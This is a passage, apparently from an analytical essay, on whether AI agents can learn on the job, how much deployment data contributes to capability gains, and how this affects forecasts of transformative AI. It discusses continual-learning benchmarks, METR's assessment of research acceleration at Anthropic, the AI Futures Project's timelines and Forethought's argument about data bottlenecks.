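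The average combines very different results across tasks. Agents quickly learned to forecast sales but learned almost nothing from a series of disease studies, where they relied on misleading correlations. They also stuck to early mistakes after feedback showed their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted well within each version of a task but kept almost no advantage when the version changed. That would be a serious weakness in a job that lasts months, because the work rarely stays the same.

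Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so their results are evidence only about learning through context and notes. Newer models, which may learn better, have since replaced the ones they tested.

*ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026) uses longer sequences, with five streams of 100 tasks arranged by difficulty and by how far skills from one task could help with another. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can add to or revise its saved skills. The benchmark also isolates the benefit of experience by comparing the agent's results from one run through the whole stream with its results from attempting each task separately.

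*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, has the most realistic tasks. One of its 120 tasks follows an engineer who maintains a computer chip. The agent compares two versions of the chip's design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. Each of these levels draws on earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and agent software used Claude Opus 5. It passed 42.2 per cent of levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7 per cent when it received feedback and could try again.

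In the second setting, the typical system passed the first level in 62.5 per cent of tasks but finished all five levels in only 8.3 per cent. That is close to the result expected from an agent that neither improved nor got worse, since a constant 62.5 per cent chance of passing each level would give a completion rate of about 9.5 per cent (0.625⁵). Because the later levels have more requirements, an agent could learn and still have a constant pass rate, so the low completion rate does not by itself show a failure to learn.

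Only a comparison with fresh copies would show how much the agents learned, and the researchers acknowledge they have not run one. The same six models passed 28.2 per cent of levels on average in one agent program and 16.8 per cent in another, so a rising score over several months might reflect better software rather than experience.

These benchmarks all give agents far less experience than six months in a job. Opus 5 ran for about 59 hours in total across the 120 different tasks of *Continual Learning Exam* in the second setting. The results show that agents can learn from experience, but they neither confirm nor refute event B.

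### Copies that learn different skills

A simple test for customer-specific learning is to try each customer's copy of the model on another customer's work. Suppose two law firms start with identical models. After six months, the first firm's copy scores 78 on that firm's work, while the second firm's copy scores 65. On the second firm's work, the second firm's copy scores 80 and the first firm's copy scores 64. Each copy then leads at its own firm, by 13 and 16 points respectively, and both leads exceed the threshold.

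Testers would have to give both copies the same documents. Otherwise, they might only discover that each copy had access to its own firm's files.

Several suppliers sell this kind of retraining for specialised models. Datawizz (2026) sells a product that turns a customer's records into training data. If staff edit a reply drafted by a customer-support model, the edit becomes an example of what they prefer, and a reopened support request counts as a bad outcome. The company describes "continuous" as "configurable, not always-on", so the models may not be updated regularly. Its announcement gives no measurements of how much they improve. In November, Microsoft also announced updates to the "continuous improvement" of AI agents (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*), but agents can improve without any change to their weights.

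Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that he had not yet seen this in general models. Companies may have reasons to prevent it. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, who argues that fixed weights build trust because a model that worked yesterday should work today. He warns that a model that keeps learning could treat users differently and create security problems. If copies remain identical, the reason may therefore be caution rather than a technical obstacle.

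### Improvement between releases

If a model learns quickly from deployment, its scores should rise between numbered releases. Independent testers could check this by running the same private test every week for a year. They would have to keep the tools, agent software and computing power per answer the same, because a model that thinks for twice as long may score higher without having learned anything.

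Even a rise measured with good controls would not show what caused it, because the developer might have continued training in RL environments and installed the new weights under the old name. The test is therefore useful for event C only if the developer also confirms that it did no such training.

Seeing no rise between releases could also mislead, because with delayed updating every gain would appear on release day, even if deployment data had produced most of it.

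Current evaluations are poorly suited to finding either pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues criticise evaluators for treating AI systems as frozen artefacts, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that government institutes test a version that stays the same until the next release. Testing a model repeatedly as it changes would help both forecasters and safety evaluators.

### Spending and terms of service

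Patel says AI companies spend billions of dollars on RL environments. If they expected more from deployment data, they would probably shift money towards collecting sessions, removing private information and turning the rest into training examples. It is unclear whether this shift has begun, because Patel's figure is not broken down by data source.

Spending is also a poor guide to deployment's share of capability gains. If a company spends $2 billion on environments and $200 million on processing customers' sessions, deployment data takes only 9 per cent of the combined budget. It could still produce most of the gain, because customers generate the sessions through their own work. Datawizz notes that a customer can reuse such data when a new base model arrives, so one year's spending may benefit several later models. Each source's share of training computation would be more informative than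 its share of spending.

Terms of service are easier to observe, because companies publish them and anyone can compare versions. The most important change would be permission to train on business customers' work by default. Consumer chats are useful too, but business accounts contain more of the long projects and local knowledge that Patel thinks models are missing.

Permission to use customer data does not show that a company trains on it. Lawyers may write broad terms in case the company needs them later, and permission to "improve the service" might cover only fixing faults. Large customers may also negotiate private contracts that differ from the published terms. A company that does not train on customer sessions could still learn from deployment by having staff or a model write new RL environments based on problems that customers met.

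Cursor trained Composer on users' sessions, so its terms must already allow training on at least some users' work. It is still unclear whether most businesses will give the developers of general assistants similar permission. Widespread refusal would be strong evidence against event C, at least if consumer data turned out to be a poor substitute.

### A worked example of the deployment share

Suppose a model rises by 15 points on a capability index in a year, while a second version, trained with equal computing power but no deployment data, rises by 11. These numbers are invented:

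deployment share = (15 − 11) ÷ 15 = 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 27 per cent

This does not qualify as event C, even though the developer has made substantial use of deployment data. The share would exceed one half only if the second version gained less than 7.5 points.

Small measurement errors can change this share considerably. If each gain could be wrong by one point in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 14 per cent (2 ÷ 14) to 38 per cent (6 ÷ 16), which is still clearly below one half. But if the second version had gained 8 points, the central estimate would be 47 per cent, with a range of 36 to 56 per cent. The developer would then need a more precise test, or several training runs, to know whether event C had happened.

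### Why outsiders may be unable to observe event C

Outsiders can measure the 15 points but not the 11. The second version may not exist, because training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive and the developer has little commercial reason to do it.

Deployment data is also hard to separate from everything else. For example, Cursor chose some artificial tasks with the help of users' feedback. These tasks are RL environments, but the company might not have created them without that feedback. It could report a high or a low deployment share for the same model, depending on how it classified them.

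Companies might also have reasons to mislead. A high share would appeal to investors because it would suggest that a company's large customer base gives it an advantage rivals cannot copy. But it might worry customers who do not want their work to improve a product their competitors also use.

Four disclosures would solve most of the problem:

1. How often the developer changes the weights, and whether customers' sessions are part of the training data.
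2. How much training computation goes to those sessions, to tasks derived from them and to other data.
3. The results of training smaller models with and without deployment data, at equal computing power and at several sizes.
4. The scores of both versions on a private test that an independent evaluator runs.

The comparison of smaller models matters most, because it supplies the missing 11 points at a reasonable cost. If the share were 10 per cent for a small model, 18 per cent for a medium one and 27 per cent for a large one (invented figures again), the trend would suggest an even higher share for the company's best model, but would not prove it, since larger models might use either kind of data differently. An evaluator could check the records without publishing customers' data or the training method. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a developer can let outside evaluators in.

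### What would refute the early and late forecasts

Patel's forecast that experience from deployment will be the main way AI improves will be the easiest to refute by the end of 2027. If the leading developers credibly state that they do not train general models on customers' sessions, event C has not happened. If they do train on them, refuting the forecast requires evidence that deployment accounts for less than half of the improvement. Without the disclosures above, the result may remain unknown.

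*AI 2027*'s forecast for event A would be wrong if inspectors found that the best internal models still came from separate training runs at the end of 2027. Even at its slower, revised pace, an Agent-2 would be due by then. Numbered public releases alone would not refute the forecast. The Manifold question about automatic weight updates has a clearer deadline of 1 January 2028, but a "no" would not show that the traders' 57 per cent was unreasonable.

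The early forecasts of event B will be harder to refute, because they are probabilities. On the assumption of a constant yearly chance, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 39 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and Patel's 2025 forecast implied 21 per cent. Suppose someone finds the two equally credible and event B has not happened by then. Their confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast should fall only from 50 per cent to:

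0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.79) ≈ 44 per cent

If event B had happened, their confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast should rise to 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 0.21), or 65 per cent. Three more years without event B would be more informative, because the forecasts imply chances of 66 and 40 per cent that it happens by the end of 2030. Confidence in his forecast would then be 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.60), or about 36 per cent.

The late forecasts, Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years and Patel's December 2025 range of 5 to 10 years, both begin in late 2030. They would be too late if, before 2030, agents learned several different white-collar jobs as well and as quickly as new employees do over six months. A six-month trial would have to begin by the middle of 2029 to show this. Success in programming alone would not be enough, because so much of a programmer's knowledge is already written down.

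The same result would surprise forecasters who gave later medians, but it would not refute their forecasts. The constant-chance formula gives a probability of about 34 per cent by the end of 2029 for Patel's 2032 forecast and about 25 per cent for Karpathy's decade. Sutton and Javed argue that learning of this kind needs new algorithms, so it would be a bigger problem for their view if the successful agents used conventional training methods.

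The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what the world might look like if the late forecasters are right. In its scenario for 2030, AI systems are useful assistants that retain relevant memories and correct their mistakes during longer tasks, but they cannot reliably learn new skills. An agent that remembers more every year would therefore be compatible with the late forecasts, unless it also got better at unfamiliar work.

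## How much timelines to transformative AI depend on it

An AI that could not reliably learn new skills in 2030 might still do the work of most full-time jobs, and so count as transformative. Forecasters disagree about how much of a typical job an AI must learn by doing it, and about whether AI could automate AI research first and use that research to make AI learn new skills reliably.

### Three views

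The waiting view is that transformative AI cannot come before event B, the arrival of an agent that learns a job as well and as fast as a person. Patel held this view in 2025. If most jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, an AI that cannot pick it up will remain an assistant, however well it does in tests. Someone who holds this view should therefore forecast transformative AI no earlier than event B.

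The research-first view is that AI will automate AI research before it learns well on the job, and that automated researchers will then work out how to give it that ability. Kokotajlo argued for this order in 2025, and Patel came to agree in November 2026. On this view, transformative AI still needs on-the-job learning, but its date depends mainly on when AI can take over research. Someone who holds this view could expect transformative AI before 2030 even if they think human researchers alone would need until the late 2030s to solve continual learning.

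On the context view, which Amodei and Mowshowitz hold in different forms, longer contexts and good notes will let models do most jobs with fixed weights. If so, failing to find a new learning method would delay transformative AI only a little.

The surveyed safety researchers were asked whether the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, not whether it would need to be one, so their answers do not settle which view is right.

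### A small probability model

A simple model shows how much the choice between these views matters. Pick a deadline, such as the end of 2030, and define three probabilities:

- A is the chance that everything else transformative AI requires is ready by the deadline.
- L is the chance that, by then, developers have a way for AI to learn on the job that goes beyond context and notes.
- q is the chance that transformative AI needs such a method.

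The chance of transformative AI by the deadline is then:

P = A × [(1 − q) + qL]

Once everything else is ready, success requires either that the new method is unnecessary (probability 1 − q) or that it is necessary and developers have it (probability qL). The table uses invented inputs, with A fixed at 0.6.

| View | q | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Context | 0.3 | 0.3 | 47% |
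| Research-first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 55% |

The first two rows differ only in how likely transformative AI is to need the new method, and this difference more than doubles the probability. In the last row, transformative AI is as likely to need the method as in the first, but automated research raises L from 0.3 to 0.9 once everything else is ready.

Raising L adds A × q times the increase in L. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore adds 32 percentage points when q is 0.9, but only 11 when q is 0.3. A breakthrough in continual learning should move timelines about three times as much for someone with the waiting view as for someone with the context view.

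The model also shows why a short timeline reveals little about a forecaster's view of continual learning. The context and research-first rows have similar totals, even though models probably don't need a new method under the context row's assumptions and probably do under the research-first row's.

L needs some care because it matters only in cases where everything else is ready and AI needs the new method. The method may be hardest to find in those cases. For instance, if models need the method because they generalise badly, the same weakness might make them poor at inventing it.

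The figure of 0.9 also depends on AI being able to automate research without first learning on the job, which Patel called implausible in December 2025. If there is only an even chance that it can, and L stays at 0.3 otherwise, the average L is 0.6 and P falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Even 38 per cent may be too high for a near deadline, because automated researchers would need time to find the method and developers would need time to apply it.

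### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence about the research-first view. Patel cited it when he shortened his timeline.

METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, along with staff surveys and data on training and computing power. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

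Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

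METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

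The doubling depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR itself warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example were 14 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of about 1.4.

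Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR also wanted far more concrete evidence to be public.

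The published findings do not show how much deployment data contributed, so they provide no evidence for or against event C. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which covers pretraining, RL, computing power, efficiency and staffing. The summary does not list customers' sessions or any measure of the benefit from training on them. It does mention past improvements in data efficiency, which would be directly relevant to how well models might learn a job, but those figures are not public.

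METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. A company could have plenty of data for the well-specified tasks in the index but lack the data to teach a model someone's job.

There is good evidence for the first half of the research-first view. Models that still learn poorly on the job already seem to be speeding up AI research. But they do so mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's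 early warning threshold for automated research.

The second half, in which faster research solves on-the-job learning, remains untested. When METR's report came out, about six years remained until the end of 2032, Patel's original median for event B. Six years of research would finish in late 2029 at twice the normal pace, in mid-2031 at 1.3 times, and in late 2028 at 3 times. So the acceleration METR measured would bring on-the-job learning forward by years even if it never increased, provided that research on learning speeds up as much as benchmark scores do. Whether it does is uncertain, because nobody has a good automatic score for six months of learning in an office.

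Evidence from other companies is less favourable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On real research work, the tasks that AI could complete were much shorter than benchmark trends implied. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable details. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect differences between companies, but it also supports the suspicion that well-specified tests exaggerate progress at real work.

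### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in response to METR's report. It had begun the year with a more cautious model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), which put fully automated programming three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

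AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In July 2026 the project estimated that measurable progress had run at about 75 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, up from its February estimate of 65 per cent.

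In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave only slightly earlier dates but used new methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were dissatisfied with relying on METR's task lengths, because nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation. They preferred to measure how many times as fast AI makes programmers, subtract one, and extrapolate the time this number takes to double. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the number is 1. After three doublings it is 8, which means programmers are nine times as fast.

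*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR is an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. The SAR forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to arrange one.

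In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, and he was the most optimistic of them about the speed of progress. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update uses several methods:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
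| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can cause an explosion | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method starts with many simulated futures and keeps those in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues derived this factor from METR's figure, and it is roughly the result of attributing 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. The predicted date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

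Several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. This surprise is a reason both to doubt the model and to check the measurement. Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why their model was wrong. If AI's true contribution were only a factor of 1.2, the method would have kept the wrong simulations.

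Mowshowitz also shortened his timelines, but by less. In his newsletter, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

None of the methods in the table includes a measure of continual learning. The forecasts implicitly assume either that research can keep speeding up without it or that it will improve along with everything else. This may be reasonable for SAR, because an AI could surpass human researchers through speed, numbers and vast knowledge while still learning slowly. But if poor learning limits research taste, extending the recent trend could give a date that is too early.

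Learning matters more for TED-AI, which must outperform experts in every white-collar job. Such an AI would also be a superhuman researcher, so TED-AI should not arrive before SAR. If "likely" means a 70 per cent chance of SAR in 2027, the forecast implies that TED-AI follows before 2028 in 50 to 93 per cent of those cases (0.35 ÷ 0.7 and 0.65 ÷ 0.7). That leaves at most a year after SAR to solve any remaining problems with on-the-job learning, which makes the forecast a strong version of the research-first view. TED-AI could still arrive before transformative AI, because many full-time jobs involve physical work.

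### Whether a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion

The research-first view assumes that AI can improve itself without experience from most of the economy. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed argument that it can. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. Forethought expects this to happen inside data centres, mainly through better software.

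In this argument, software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. It requires many experiments, but researchers can reuse the same data in each one. AI companies also employ AI researchers, so they have complete access to the job they are trying to automate. If a model is poor at choosing experiments, for example, the company can see where it fails and make practice tasks for that weakness.

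Forethought expects the process to slow, partly because AI that surpasses the best humans will have to create better examples from scratch. Developers currently improve their data by drawing on human expertise, for instance by paying bankers to demonstrate how they build financial models.

The other difficulty is teaching models about new research methods. Models understand the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few papers will not be enough for a model that needs many varied examples to learn a concept. AI will have to produce those examples or learn more efficiently.

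Progress can still speed up despite either delay. Suppose successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, but poor data makes each take 50 per cent longer. They then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 to 31.5 months, but each advance still comes faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

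Automated researchers would then develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. They might improve training or in-context learning, create better synthetic data, or find a completely new approach. Forethought lists Patel's two suggestions, dreaming and on-policy self-distillation, among the promising ways to use synthetic data.

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on programming and mathematics could still work in ordinary jobs, because a training procedure can work on tasks that a particular network it trained cannot do. AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess cannot play Go. Human learning likewise evolved for life on the savannah, yet people now use it to study string theory. Automated researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as using accounting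 software or playing a large online game.

Gathering the remaining data might not take long. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Learning from these recordings could produce event B without event C, because they do not come from the model's own deployment.

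The best objection, which Forethought concedes, is that the data problem could delay the start of the intelligence explosion. Programming data is abundant, but little data shows good research taste, and practice in RL environments still does not transfer very widely. If that continues, companies may have to build training data for most parts of AI research before AI can take over the research. METR's findings weaken the objection for research tasks with clear answers but provide much less evidence about research taste.

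The conclusion that progress keeps accelerating also depends on a lack of good data slowing each stage by roughly the same factor. If the three advances took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would have with good data, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought thinks AI will escape this problem once it can learn new concepts without a large human library. That is plausible, but it assumes a large improvement in sample efficiency early enough in the explosion to matter.

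Forethought takes another objection more seriously, though it classes the problem as a shortage of computing power. Some algorithms bring large gains only when developers also train larger models. Computing power grows slowly during a software explosion, so an explosion might never start if software would have improved half as fast without larger models.

### An explosion through deployment

Patel (2025) argues for the reverse order, in which models first learn on the job and the explosion follows as copies of a model pool what they learn throughout the economy. His explosion would be a strong form of event C because deployment provides the growth in capability itself, whereas in Forethought's account it teaches an already superhuman learner the details of particular jobs.

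If he is right, the small probability model understates how much depends on learning. It treats A as fixed, but a model that pools lessons from many jobs would also gain other abilities that transformative AI needs. Suppose solving learning raises A from 0.6 to 0.8, while A stays at 0.6 otherwise. With q at 0.9 and L at 0.3:

P = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 28 per cent

The original result was 22 per cent. If L rises to 0.9, P becomes about 73 per cent instead of 55, so progress on learning has a larger effect.

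It is less clear that pooled learning would keep accelerating. The number of different jobs is limited, and Patel himself expected diminishing returns from extra copies. More copies also provide more examples, but they don't make events happen sooner. A thousand agents can observe a thousand product launches at once, but none can find out this week whether a product will still be selling in two years. Capability would probably rise quickly across existing jobs, then more slowly unless the model also learns to do AI research.

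Pooling would also need customers' permission. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses currently attract customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects many firms to eventually accept an AI trained only for their own use, because they could benefit without helping competitors. These private arrangements could automate much work, but they would prevent the pooling that Patel's explosion depends on. An explosion inside data centres would need much less cooperation from customers, at least until AI began learning their jobs.
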